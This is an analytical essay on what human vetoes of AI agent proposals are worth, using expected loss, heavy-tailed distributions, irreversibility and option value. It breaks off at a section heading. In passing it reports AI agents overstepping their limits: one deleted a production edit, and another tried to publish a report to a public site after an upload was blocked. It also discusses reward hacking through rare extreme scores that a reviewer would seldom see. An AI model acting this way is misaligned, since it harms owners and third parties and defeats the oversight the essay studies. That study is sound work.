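# Rare vetoes and catastrophic harm: how heavy tails and irreversibility affect the value of human review of AI proposals

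## What a veto is worth and how to count it

In human review of AI proposals, an AI system proposes an action and a person can refuse it before the system carries it out. Review matters most for AI agents, programs that work through a task over many steps and can delete files, send messages or spend money along the way. Until August 2026, Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, waited by default for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these approval prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but they rejected 39% of the agent's plans. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made an automated check, rather than the user's approval, the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions.

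Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to override its output and stop it, although a later amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for one large group of systems. The article requires the ability to refuse but sets no number of refusals, so someone who approves everything for a year might still meet the standard.

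Two different arguments could justify keeping a human reviewer who seems dispensable because they approve 97 of every 100 proposals. The first is that people judge better than the machine on average. The second is that a few of their refusals prevent disasters, which would justify keeping them even if they judge no better on average, or worse. Stanislav Petrov is the usual example of the second. In September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack, and Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the alarm false and did not pass it up as real. We would learn almost nothing about the value of that decision by comparing average accuracy.

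### Terms

A *proposal* is an action that an AI system puts forward and will carry out unless someone stops it. The *reviewer*, normally a human, decides beforehand whether to stop it. A *veto* is a decision to stop a proposal, and a *wrong veto* stops one that would have done good. The reviewer's *catch rate* is the share of harmful proposals they veto.

*Expected value* is the sum of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability, and *expected loss* is the same sum for losses. *The Value of Information in War* gives the example of someone who goes out without an umbrella on a day with a 10% chance of heavy rain, which would ruin a $500 suit. The expected loss is $50.

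Losses are *heavy-tailed* when their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows, so one extreme case can outweigh all the others together. Wealth, unlike height, is heavy-tailed, and one billionaire in a stadium can own more than the rest of the crowd combined. The most familiar heavy-tailed form is the power law, in which the chance of a loss above x falls as x to the power of minus alpha, where alpha is the *tail exponent*. A smaller alpha means a heavier tail.

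An outcome is *irreversible* if nobody can later undo it with acceptable effort or expense. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes roughly this kind of loss, in which months of work disappeared from a production server. Size and irreversibility are separate properties. A bank can often recall a very large mistaken payment, but even a small archive is lost for good if its only copy is deleted. Anthropic's severity scale for agent errors combines the two properties, with overwriting a scratch file rated 0, deleting rows from a production database rated 7, and company-wide harm that nobody can reverse rated 10. The distinction matters because vetoing an irreversible action has an additional benefit, its *option value*, which is the value of keeping a choice open until people know more.

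### The accounting

Suppose an agent makes *N* proposals in a year. Let *x* be what a given proposal is worth if the agent carries it out, compared with nothing happening: positive if it does good, negative if it does harm. Without review, the year is worth the sum of every *x*. With review, it is worth the sum over the approved proposals only, less a cost *c* for looking at each of the *N*. Now subtract the first total from the second. Every approved proposal drops out, because it adds the same *x* to both sides, and what remains is

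direct value of review = (losses on vetoed proposals) − (gains on vetoed proposals) − *cN*

or, in words, the expected loss that vetoes remove, minus the benefits that wrong vetoes throw away, minus the cost of looking.

An approval, then, leaves the outcome as it would have been with no reviewer. The benefit of information lies in the better outcomes that follow from better decisions, a principle that *Value of Science 105* (Kuwayama, 2021) states for scientific research. A 97% approval rate therefore implies that review can directly benefit the outcomes of at most 3% of proposals, but it doesn't limit how large that benefit is.

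Nobody knows in advance what a proposal will do, so the value of vetoing it has to be an expected value. A proposal with one chance in a thousand of causing a $10 million loss carries an expected loss of $10,000. Vetoing it is worth that much, less the expected benefit of the proposal, even though the veto will prevent no loss in 999 cases out of 1,000.

The formula also assumes that nothing happens after a veto, but agents usually try something else. When the automated check in Claude Code blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route, so a wrong veto mostly just means one retry, according to Anthropic. The replacement can also be worse than the original. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the automated check stopped it. Strictly, the value of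 a veto is the value of the outcome that follows it minus the value of the outcome the proposal would have produced, and the formula sets the first term to zero for simplicity.

Human review costs the reviewer's wage and also delays work while the agent waits. Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted the automated check, users completed about 25% more code submissions, though the adopters may well differ from other customers in ways that explain some of the gap. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that requiring confirmation of every action can cancel the value of delegating.

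Several effects of review never appear in this account, because they do not pass through a particular veto:

- Deterrence. If the people who configure an agent, or the agent itself, adjust to the prospect of refusal, some harmful proposals never arise. The direct account then credits the reviewer with nothing, and the better the deterrence works, the fewer vetoes there are to count.
- Learning. Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. It drew them from sessions where an employee had denied the action or where someone had flagged it afterwards, so a human refusal in one session helped to measure a safeguard for many others.
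- Accountability. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) lists dignity, legitimacy and accountability among the values that human oversight can promote, and adds that people trust a system more when they know a human takes part in its decisions.

Oversight also includes more than vetoes. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) name auditing after the fact, monitoring in real time and steering as its key practices, and the value of those has to be assessed separately. The direct value of vetoes is the easiest part to calculate, but it can understate what a reviewer contributes. It can also overstate that contribution if the reviewer's presence makes everyone else less careful.

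### A worked example

Take an agent that makes 100,000 proposals a year, of which 100 are harmful.

| Kind of proposal | Number | Effect of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 99,900 | gains $20 | +$1,998,000 |
| Small harm | 90 | costs $100 | −$9,000 |
| Serious harm | 9 | costs $10,000 | −$90,000 |
| Largest harm | 1 | costs $10 million | −$10,000,000 |

The harm totals $10,099,000, and a single proposal accounts for 99% of it. Reviewing a proposal costs $1, so a year of review costs $100,000. To keep things simple, neither of the two reviewers below ever issues a wrong veto.

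Reviewer A vetoes 99 harmful proposals but misses the largest. Those vetoes save $99,000, but the review costs $100,000, so the employer loses $1,000 that year. Reviewer B misses the same 99 and vetoes only the largest, which saves $10 million, or $9.9 million after the cost of review.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Vetoes in the year | 99 | 1 |
| Catch rate | 99% | 1% |
| Loss removed | $99,000 | $10,000,000 |
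| Share of total loss removed | about 1% | about 99% |
| Net of review cost | −$1,000 | +$9,900,000 |

B does not need to be reliable for review to pay for itself. If B had only a 1% chance of spotting the $10 million proposal and caught nothing else, the expected saving would be $100,000, which is the cost of a year's review. With any higher chance, the expected saving would exceed the cost.

The example assumes B's talent, and real reviewers may have nothing like it. When Anthropic planted a dangerous command in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, 13.6% of them refused it. The example also treats one $10 million proposal a year as a known fact, but in practice somebody would have to estimate that long-run average from very few cases. The example does show that a reviewer's catch rate can be no guide to the reviewer's value when a few proposals account for most of the loss.

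*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule for deciding when to review, which compares the cost of reviewing one action with the expected harm from one unreviewed action. In the simplest case, the rule is to review everything if the harm exceeds the cost and nothing otherwise. (If errors spread from one unreviewed action to the next, some review can be worthwhile even when the harm is below the cost. In the book's illustration, people still check about a fifth of actions when the harm is a third of the review cost.) In the example here, the expected harm is about $101 per proposal and a review costs $1, so under this rule every proposal should be reviewed. But the rule is based on review removing the harm, and reviewer A removes only 99 cents of the $101, so paying A $1 per review loses money. The review cost should be compared with the loss that this particular reviewer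 would remove.

B's $10 million value assumes that the agent would otherwise run without review. Such an agent would lose its owner about $8.1 million a year, and an owner who knew the figures would switch it off. Compared with a switched-off agent, B is worth about $1.8 million, which is the $1,998,000 of ordinary gains less $99,000 for the harms B misses and $100,000 for reviewing. A is worth nothing on this comparison, because the agent still loses $8.1 million under A's supervision and the owner should still switch it off. Which baseline is right depends on what the owner would do without a reviewer. Many people do run agents unreviewed. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether.

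### Measures that leave out the stakes

Counting a reviewer's interventions, or measuring the information in the reviewer's choices, leaves out the stakes. Reviewer A vetoes 99 times as often as reviewer B, and by Claude Shannon's standard formula, A's decisions carry about 1,130 bits a year, compared with 18 for B's.

In a 1966 paper reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), Ronald Howard observed that Shannon's measure of information depends only on probabilities. If ruin on the stock market and an exotic supper are equally likely, news of either one carries the same amount of information. Howard proposed to value information by how much it improves the best available decision. His example is a company bidding for a contract, unsure of its own costs, which lie between 0 and 1, and of the lowest rival bid, which lies between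 0 and 2. Although the second range is only twice as wide as the first, learning the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as learning the costs, because the company can do far more with it, either bidding just below the rival or staying out. By the same measure, a reviewer's attention is valuable where it could change a decision that matters.

Accuracy is no better a measure. Someone who approves all 100,000 proposals without reading them decides correctly 99.9% of the time. Reviewer A makes 99 more correct decisions than that, and B makes one more. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that overall accuracy misleads when most actions are benign, but it focuses mainly on false alarms, which at a rate of 1% would come to 10,000 in a million benign actions. In the example, a 1% rate would mean 999 wrong vetoes and about $20,000 in lost gains, which is significant compared with A's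 savings but trivial compared with B's.

Weighting errors by severity is a clear improvement on counting them equally, but it can still understate a catastrophe. Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) scores an automated guard, which decides which actions a person must see, by expected cost instead of accuracy. The guard gets 1 penalty point for sending the person a safe action, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one it should have blocked. Turan acknowledges choosing the 50 by hand. If every harmful proposal belongs in the 50-point class, reviewer A gets 50 points for a single miss and reviewer B gets 4,950 for 99 misses. Moving the ninety small harms to the 5-point class lowers B's total to 900. A still wins easily because every miss in the top class gets the same penalty, even though one of the harms in this example is about a hundred times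 as large as all the others combined.

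## The case from heavy-tailed harm

The worked example assumed that one proposal accounted for 99% of a year's harm. The argument from heavy tails is that real losses can be similarly concentrated. If so, a few vetoes can account for most of the harm that review prevents, as they did for reviewer B. The argument depends on the share of total losses that comes from the worst cases, and a short formula gives that share when losses follow a power law.

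### How much the worst cases hold

Suppose each harmful proposal causes a loss of at least *m*, and the chance that the loss exceeds *x* is (*m*/*x*)^alpha. The losses then follow a Pareto distribution, the simplest power law. If alpha is above 1, the average loss is *m* × alpha/(alpha − 1). If alpha is 1 or less, the average is infinite and the formula below does not apply.

The worst fraction *p* of cases are those above some threshold *t*. By definition (*m*/*t*)^alpha = *p*, so *t* = *m* × *p*^(−1/alpha). Above any threshold a power law has the same shape as the whole, so the average loss among these worst cases is *t* × alpha/(alpha − 1). They contribute *p* times that amount to the overall average. Dividing by the overall average cancels alpha/(alpha − 1) and leaves *p* × *t*/*m*, which gives

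share of total loss from the worst fraction *p* = *p*^(1 − 1/alpha)

For losses that fall off exponentially from zero, which are not heavy-tailed, the corresponding share is *p* × (1 − ln *p*).

| Losses | Worst 10% | Worst 1% | Worst 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, alpha 1.1 | 81% | 66% | 43% |
| Power law, alpha 1.5 | 46% | 22% | 4.6% |
| Power law, alpha 2 | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| Power law, alpha 3 | 22% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
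| Exponential | 33% | 5.6% | 0.1% |

If losses follow a power law with an exponent of 1.1, the worst 1% of harmful proposals account for two thirds of the total loss. At 1.5 they account for 22%, and the case for relying on a few vetoes is already much weaker. At 3 they account for less than they would under exponential losses, although the power law overtakes the exponential further out in the tail. The exponent therefore matters much more than whether losses are classed as heavy-tailed.

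Log-normal losses, whose logarithms follow a bell curve, are heavy-tailed like power-law losses, and the wider their spread, the more of the total loss comes from the worst cases. The worst 1% of cases account for 9% of the total loss if the natural logarithm of the loss has a standard deviation of 1, and 37% if the standard deviation is 2.

The worked example is more extreme than anything in the table. For the worst 1% of harmful proposals to account for 99% of the expected loss, alpha would have to be about 1.002.

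Multiplying these shares by the fraction of the worst cases that a reviewer catches gives the reviewer's value. A reviewer who vetoes half of the worst 1% of harmful proposals and nothing else stops one harmful proposal in 200. This removes 33% of the expected loss at an exponent of 1.1 and 2.3% at an exponent of 3. Vetoing one harmful proposal in 200 at random would remove 0.5% at either exponent. Rare vetoes therefore prevent much of the expected loss only if the reviewer is better than chance at picking out the large cases and the exponent is low.

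The forum post *What’s Hard About Long Tails?* makes a similar argument about repairs. In its example, a fire insurer studies every big fire and prevents that kind of fire from recurring. After some decades the insurer has eliminated 95% of fires, but its expected loss is still infinite, because the once-a-century fires have different causes. Whether the expected loss is infinite also depends on the exponent, which the post leaves ambiguous. Claims of around *N* million dollars arrive every *N*^1.5 months. If that means claims of *N* million or more, alpha is 1.5, the expected loss is finite, and preventing the smallest 95% of fires removes 63% of it. The expected loss is infinite only if *N*^1.5 describes the density of claims, whose exponent is alpha plus 1, so that alpha is 0.5.

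### Exponents from other fields

To fit an exponent, analysts usually set aside all but the largest losses. The Hill estimator, a standard method, takes roughly the largest 1% to 5% of them. It averages the amounts by which their logarithms exceed the logarithm of the smallest one in that group, and 1 divided by that average is the estimate of alpha. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, review exponents from many fields, including these:

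| Kind of loss | Tail exponent |
|---|---|
| Bank operational losses, eight business lines | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Detected fraud in firms | 0.65 |
| Cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta | about 0.85 |
| Earthquake losses | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| Most major damage classes in a Swiss insurance solvency test (default values) | 1 to 2 |

Most of these are at or below 1, where the expected loss is infinite in the model and the share formula breaks down. Taken at face value, they support the argument more strongly than any row of the earlier table. But Chen and Wang chose their examples to show that infinite-mean models are useful, so fields with lighter tails are mostly missing. For example, they note that returns on financial assets typically have a finite mean.

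Bank operational losses are probably the closest match to the mistakes of an AI agent, since they include clerical errors, fraud and failed computer systems. The fitted exponent was below 1 in six of the eight business lines, but significantly so in only two. In the other six, the data could not rule out a finite expected loss. Estimators of this kind also tend to overstate how heavy the tail is when data are scarce. *Infinite mean models and the LDA for operational risk* (Chavez-Demoulin, Embrechts and Neslehova, 2006) examines the consequences of such heavy tails for banks, including whether the usual assumptions about diversification still hold. The owner of a new agent should not expect to estimate its exponent better than a bank can with decades of records.

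In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) analyzed 956 data breaches, mainly in the United States, from 2000 to late 2008. For breaches of more than about 70,000 personal records, they estimated a power-law exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. They tested the power law against the stretched exponential, a more flexible curve with a second parameter. Above 70,000 records, the extra parameter did not improve the fit. Below that size, the power law alone did not fit, so the exponent describes only large breaches.

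Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) returned to the question with more data in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*. They counted 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records between January 2007 and April 2015. These made up 12% of the breaches of known size but contained 99% of the records. The tail exponent fell from 0.57 to 0.37 over the period, so the tail grew heavier. They note that at an exponent of 0.7, the largest breach should be about 0.43 times as large as all the others combined, or 30% of the total.

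Both studies measure breaches in records rather than money, and the cost of a breach may not rise in proportion to its size. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) also describes work that fitted a log-normal curve to breach sizes, with a power law only for the large ones. That difference may not matter much for the value of rare vetoes, because a log-normal with a wide spread also puts much of the total in a few large breaches.

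None of these figures comes from AI agents. Fitting an exponent for agents would require a large set of incidents with a loss attached to each. The standard error of the Hill estimate is roughly alpha divided by the square root of the number of tail cases. If the true exponent is 1.1, a standard error of 0.1, which is small enough to tell 1.1 from 1.5 with some confidence, requires about 120 tail cases. If the tail is the largest 5% of losses, that means about 2,400 incidents. The 52 real cases of overstepping in Anthropic's test would supply two or three tail cases. Anthropic's severity scores would not help, because a score of 10 does not mean ten times the loss of a score of 1. Applying a bank's exponent to an AI agent is therefore an analogy, and it needs reasons for thinking that agents' mistakes resemble a bank's.

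### Why an agent's mistakes might have heavier tails

One reason AI harm can be heavy-tailed is that many copies of a model can share the same flaw, whereas a thousand employees tend to make different mistakes. Say 1,000 systems each have a one-in-1,000 chance of an error that costs $100. The expected total loss is $100 whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the total will almost never exceed a few hundred dollars. If one shared flaw strikes all the systems together, there is a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $100,000, and a single veto in the right place could prevent that entire loss.

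Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that many small shocks largely average out when they are independent and local, but that when the parts of a system depend on each other, one shock can spread and outweigh all the rest. Their examples include the 2008 financial crisis and the nineteenth-century potato famine, in which reliance on a single crop left farmers exposed to the same disease.

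A second reason is that the size of a loss depends on what an agent has permission to access. Maillart and Sornette traced the exponent for data breaches to the sizes of the organizations involved. The largest breaches grow with the number of employees *S*, roughly as *S*^1.3, so a breach of *V* records requires an organization whose size is at least proportional to *V*^(1/1.3). The share of organizations above a given size is roughly inversely proportional to that size, so the share large enough for such a breach falls as *V*^−0.77, close to the 0.7 in the data. They inferred that once an intruder is inside, a large theft is about as likely as a small one. If agents' mistakes work the same way, the tail of the losses will follow the tail of what owners let agents access.

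This explanation also implies that the exponent may not apply to a single owner. A company cannot lose more records than it holds, so its losses must have a lighter tail than those of all companies pooled. An exponent of 0.7 might be right for a regulator or an AI developer with customers of every size, but badly wrong for a small firm with one agent.

In the discussion under *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, one participant recalls a case of software with too much access. In August 2012, somebody at Knight Capital, then the largest high-frequency trader in US equities, accidentally connected a testing component to the real market, where it generated random orders. The firm fixed the problem after about 45 minutes, but by then the damage had ruined the firm. The faulty deployment was the proposal worth vetoing, rather than any single order.

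Search could also make tails heavier. An agent often considers many actions and proposes the one with the highest score, but the score only estimates what people want. Suppose the score is far too high for one option in 1,000. An agent that chose at random would propose such an option once in 1,000 times, while an agent that compares 1,000 options and takes the best score will propose one 63% of the time.

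*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when errors like this cancel the benefit of searching. It treats the score as an option's true value plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, independent of the true value, and has a much heavier tail than the true value does, options with extremely high scores are worth no more, on average, than options picked at random, because an extremely high score almost always comes from an extreme error. If the error instead has a very light tail and the true value has no upper limit, demanding higher and higher scores raises the expected true value without limit.

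Developers often train a language model to earn high scores while penalizing it for moving away from an earlier version, with the distance measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues' main theorem is that if scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no penalty by producing extreme scores very rarely. Suppose scores follow a power law with an exponent of 3 and a minimum of 1, so that the average is 1.5. If training raises the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand, the average doubles to about 3, but the divergence is only 0.013. The model behaves as it did before in 999 cases out of 1,000, so its reviewer would see long runs of ordinary proposals.

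In the theorem, an option whose score comes from an error is no better than average, but that doesn't make it disastrous. It causes harm only if whatever inflates the score also does damage, for example because the agent takes resources from something people care about. That would violate the theorem's assumption that error and value are independent, an assumption that Kwa and colleagues already think fails in practice.

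Their experiments do not show heavy tails either. They examined the scores that two small open models gave to 30,000 random sequences and 16,000 sequences written by another model. Most of the distributions looked close to normal and one was ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-scoring text and found only modest scores. They could search only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so they might have missed rare extremes, and a score for chat replies may behave differently from a score for actions on real systems. Still, heavy-tailed error is so far a possible mechanism with little direct support from the models they tested.

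### Limits that cut off the tail

An owner can also cut off the tail by capping losses. If alpha is 1.1 and permissions cap every loss at 1,000 times the smallest one, the expected loss falls by 46% before any review, and the worst 1% of cases account for 37% of the remaining expected loss instead of 66%. Vetoing the entire worst 1% is then worth about 70% less. A spending limit or a read-only account may be much cheaper than a reviewer, and it reduces the need for rare vetoes.

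A commenter on *What's Hard About Long Tails?* points out that an insurer's liability is capped, so its claims can't exceed the policy limits even if every past claim fits a power law perfectly. A good fit to past losses therefore doesn't prove that much larger losses are possible. But a contract only limits what one party pays. If an agent destroys $50 million of other people's property and its owner's liability is capped at $5 million, other people still bear the remaining $45 million. A regulator would count that loss, though a reviewer employed by the owner might reasonably ignore it.

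Wheatley and colleagues found strong statistical evidence that data breaches also have a maximum size. In the version of their model with a fixed maximum and exponent, the maximum is 152 million records and the exponent is 0.47. The mean is then finite, but the maximum is still 3,000 times the smallest breach counted, so the losses remain concentrated. The worst 1% of large breaches account for about a third of the records, and the worst 10% account for 86%. They also found that the maximum was rising, and expected it to grow by half over five years. The maximum harm from AI agents may well rise too as owners give them access to more.

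A cap on an agent's permissions reduces the harm it can do, whereas a cap on its score can make it indifferent to the cases a reviewer most needs to catch. Kwa and colleagues observe that a bounded score prevents the failure in their theorems, but they warn about using one where the real stakes are heavy-tailed. If developers clip a stock-trading agent's rewards to a fixed range, for example, the agent has no incentive to consider huge gains or losses.

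### When harm can spread

Taleb and colleagues draw the most demanding conclusion from heavy tails. Under their precautionary principle, nobody should take an action with a suspected risk of severe harm to the public at large without scientific near-certainty that it is safe, and whoever proposes it bears the burden of proof. They refuse to weigh benefits against possible ruin, partly because small risks of ruin add up over repeated actions and partly because they treat the harm from ruin as infinite. A reviewer who adopted the principle would veto any such proposal, whatever its promised benefits, unless somebody could show that it was safe.

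However, Taleb and colleagues apply the principle only when a heavy tail is combined with systemic harm, meaning harm that can spread. When the tail is heavy but the harm is local, they recommend rigorous risk management, with ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. They class small amounts of nuclear power as local, even though the fitted exponent for nuclear accidents is 0.6 to 0.7. So by their own standard, a very low exponent alone does not justify a veto that ignores benefits.

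The harm from most of a coding agent's proposals would also be local. Deleting a company's only database could bankrupt the company, but the damage would mostly stay there. The principle would apply to proposals whose effects copy themselves or pass through systems that everyone shares, such as releasing software that spreads by itself. Few proposals are of this kind, and the principle can help only if a reviewer recognizes them.

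The most direct criticism of Taleb and colleagues also concerns this classification. They apply the principle to genetically modified crops, which they say can spread uncontrollably. Tagliabue (2015), in *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole*, replied that these crops do not form a single category, that each has its own risks and benefits, and that none can spread uncontrollably across the planet. He accepts their general account of risk for the sake of argument but disputes its main application. Beard and Polfer (2017), in *Should We Be Worried About GMOs?*, advise regulators to consider the role a new organism could play in wider systems, whether or not anyone engineered it. The same advice seems right for AI agents, because what a proposal connects to is a better guide to whether its harm can spread than the fact that an AI system made it.

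Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, raises a general problem for precautionary principles. In one formal version, an option is unacceptable if it is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to lead to an equally bad catastrophe, provided that neither chance is negligible. Stewart proves that this conflicts with the very weak assumption that, in at least one pair of options, the riskier one is still acceptable. The conflict remains even if nobody can assign exact probabilities to the outcomes. A defender of the principle can reject the assumption, but then no benefit, however large, could justify a meaningful increase in the chance of catastrophe.

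As an alternative, Stewart considers applying trade-off reasoning first and precautionary reasoning second. For example, a proposal might gain $20,000 if all goes well but could cause a $10 million loss. If reasonable estimates of the chance of that loss run from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the expected loss lies between $1,000 and $100,000. Whether approval is better than a veto then depends on which estimate is used, so the reviewer turns to precaution and vetoes. If the estimates run only from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the expected loss is at most $10,000, so the reviewer approves even though the catastrophe remains possible.

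## The case from irreversible harm

Vetoing an irreversible action can be worthwhile even when the largest possible loss is modest. Suppose an agent proposes to delete the only copy of an old dataset. Deletion would save $500 in storage costs over the next three months and $3,500 after that. There is a 10% chance that a customer will need the data for work worth $30,000, and the company will find out in three months. If the customer doesn't need them, the data are worthless. The losses are not heavy-tailed, because none can exceed $30,000.

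| Choice | Data not needed (90%) | Data needed (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | +$4,000 | −$26,000 | +$1,000 |
| Keep forever | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Wait three months, then decide | +$3,500 | $0 | +$3,150 |

The company does better to wait three months than to delete the data now or keep them forever, because waiting costs only $500 and the company can still delete the data afterwards if nobody needs them. A reviewer who vetoes the deletion therefore gains the company $2,150 on average, provided that somebody reconsiders the proposal in three months. If nobody ever does, the veto loses the company $1,000, because keeping the data forever is worse than deleting them now.

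Now suppose the IT department has a backup and could restore the data for $600. Deleting now would then be worth $3,590, more than waiting, so the reviewer should approve. Only the cost of undoing the deletion has changed; the data are as valuable as before, and the customer is as likely to need them.

The argument from irreversibility is separate from the one about heavy tails. Backups weaken it, while spending limits weaken the argument from heavy tails. Both arguments apply when an action is enormous and irreversible.

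### Bernanke's rule

The economist Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, worked out when to commit to something irreversible. In the model of Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, an investor can start a project now or wait a period. Nobody can reverse the project after it starts. Waiting makes it more expensive, for example because of lost output, but new information arrives in the meantime. The investor should commit now only if

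cost of delay > (probability that committing proves a mistake) × (expected size of the mistake if it is one)

The size of the mistake is what the investor would pay, after the bad news, to have the choice back. For the dataset, the cost of delay is $500 and the probability of a mistake is 10%. The size of the mistake is $26,500, which is the $30,000 of lost work minus the $3,500 of storage costs that the company still saves. Multiplying the probability by the size gives $2,650 for the right-hand side. This exceeds the cost of delay by $2,150, the same advantage of waiting as before.

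With the backup, the company could correct the mistake for $600, so the right-hand side falls to $60 and the reviewer should approve. The two sides are equal when restoring the data costs $5,000, so for this proposal a reviewer can treat deletion as irreversible if restoring the data would cost more than that.

Bernanke wanted to explain why investment collapses in recessions, and his main example shows how strong the reason to wait can be. A cartel of energy exporters has just formed, and nobody knows whether it will last. Investors can build energy-hungry machines, which earn more if the cartel collapses, or energy-saving machines, which earn more if it survives. Waiting can be better than building either kind, even though both are certain to earn something and idle resources earn nothing, because investors cannot convert one kind of machine into the other. Suppose the cartel has an even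 chance of surviving the next period and investors value next period's returns at 90% of this period's. They will build nothing if, whether or not the cartel lasts, the wrong machine earns less than about 82% of what the right one earns. A reviewer would face a similar choice if an agent proposed to convert a company's records permanently to one of two formats before anyone knew which format its customers would use.

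### Why the good outcomes drop out

Bernanke's rule depends on the probability and size of a mistake, but not on the size of the gain if all goes well. Suppose deleting unneeded data would save $100,000 after the first three months instead of $3,500, with everything else unchanged. Deleting now would then be worth $87,850 on average instead of $1,000. Waiting would be worth $90,000, so it would still be better by $2,150, the same amount as before. This is because, if the news is good, the company can delete the data after three months and still save the $100,000.

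Bernanke concludes that a project's expected present value is an unreliable guide to when to commit. An investor might be right to start a project with a small positive value and postpone one with a far larger value. The result does not depend on a dislike of risk, since even an investor who enjoys risk gains from avoiding a mistake if the price is low enough. The journal version, Bernanke (1983), describes the investor as choosing between the extra returns from committing early and the benefits of better information.

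An agent's argument about how much a proposal could gain is therefore often irrelevant to the reviewer's decision. A gain that will still be available next week is no reason to approve an irreversible action today. If waiting would forfeit the gain, that loss counts against delay, and a large enough loss can justify immediate approval. Refusal can also cause irreversible harm, as when a reviewer holds up an urgent security fix.

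Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, clarified what the principle means for projects that earn profits period after period. In his model, profits move up or down one step at a time, and a firm compares entering now with waiting until profits rise by one step. Either way, it collects the same profits after the rise. By waiting, it gives up the profits before then but lowers the present value of the entry cost, because it pays later, or never if the rise doesn't come. At an interest rate of 5%, for example, postponing a $100,000 payment by one year saves about $4,760 in present value, so the firm should wait only if it would earn less than that during the year. The "bad news" can therefore be even a period in which the project makes money, but too little to justify paying for it yet.

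Maoz also points out that the principle reverses for decisions to leave a project. A firm that is thinking of closing a factory for good can ignore how much worse conditions might get, since it could still close later. It should consider how much better they might get, because it would regret missing the improvement. Deleting a dataset, cancelling a contract and shutting down a service are decisions of this kind. A company would regret deleting a dataset, for example, if it later learned that the data were more valuable than it had thought. The reviewer should therefore ask what news, good or bad, would make the company regret the action.

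Later work extended the principle to more general patterns of returns. In *Real Options and the Universal Bad News Principle*, Boyarchenko and Levendorskǐi state the rules for when to act in terms of the record lows of a stream of payoffs.

### Quasi-option value

Environmental economists had reached a closely related idea a few years before Bernanke. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in work published the same year, considered whether to develop natural land when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if preserved. Development is permanent, but if the land is preserved at first, people can learn more about its value before deciding again. Arrow and Fisher called the value of this learning *quasi-option value*, and Henry called it *option value*.

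Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple two-period version. For the dataset, the formula is

quasi-option value = E[max(keep, delete)] − max(E[keep], E[delete])

where E is the expected value, and "keep" and "delete" are the values of those two choices in three months' time. If the company will know whether it needs the data, it can expect $3,150. If it has to decide without knowing, its best choice is to delete, which is worth 90% of $3,500 less 10% of $26,500, or $500. The quasi-option value is the difference, $2,650. It can never be negative, because someone who learns which choice is better can always ignore the news and do what they would have done anyway.

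The figure matches the right-hand side of Bernanke's rule only because the company would delete the data in three months if it learned nothing. If the chance of needing the data were 20%, a company that learned nothing would keep them. The quasi-option value would then be $2,800 and the right-hand side of Bernanke's rule $5,300. Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that the two concepts are distinct.

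In the original example the veto is worth $2,150, not either of these figures, because waiting also costs $500. Fisher argues that quasi-option value equals the value of being able to postpone an investment, a concept from the finance literature. But his proof cancels terms that differ when the best choice without learning is to act at once, as it is here, and the two values differ by the $500. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, notes the same distinction, citing later work by Christian Traeger. It also warns against adding quasi-option value to the other benefits. The gain comes from deciding in a better order, so a comparison of acting now with waiting and then choosing well already includes it.

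Arrow, Fisher and Henry established their result for all-or-nothing choices, where the prospect of learning can strengthen the case for waiting but not the case for an irreversible step. A veto is usually all or nothing, but an agent might propose an amount, such as how many servers to buy. Economists disagree about how far the result extends to such choices. In a model by Larry Epstein, a firm buys equipment now and hires workers after it learns the price of its product. If workers are poor substitutes for equipment, the firm buys more equipment when it expects to learn, to take advantage of a high price. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, defend the result by asking whether learning moves the first decision closer to the most flexible one, which need not be the smallest. They consider the remaining exceptions special and probably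 unimportant in practice. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a smaller action always leaves more options open.

### Waiting has to bring information

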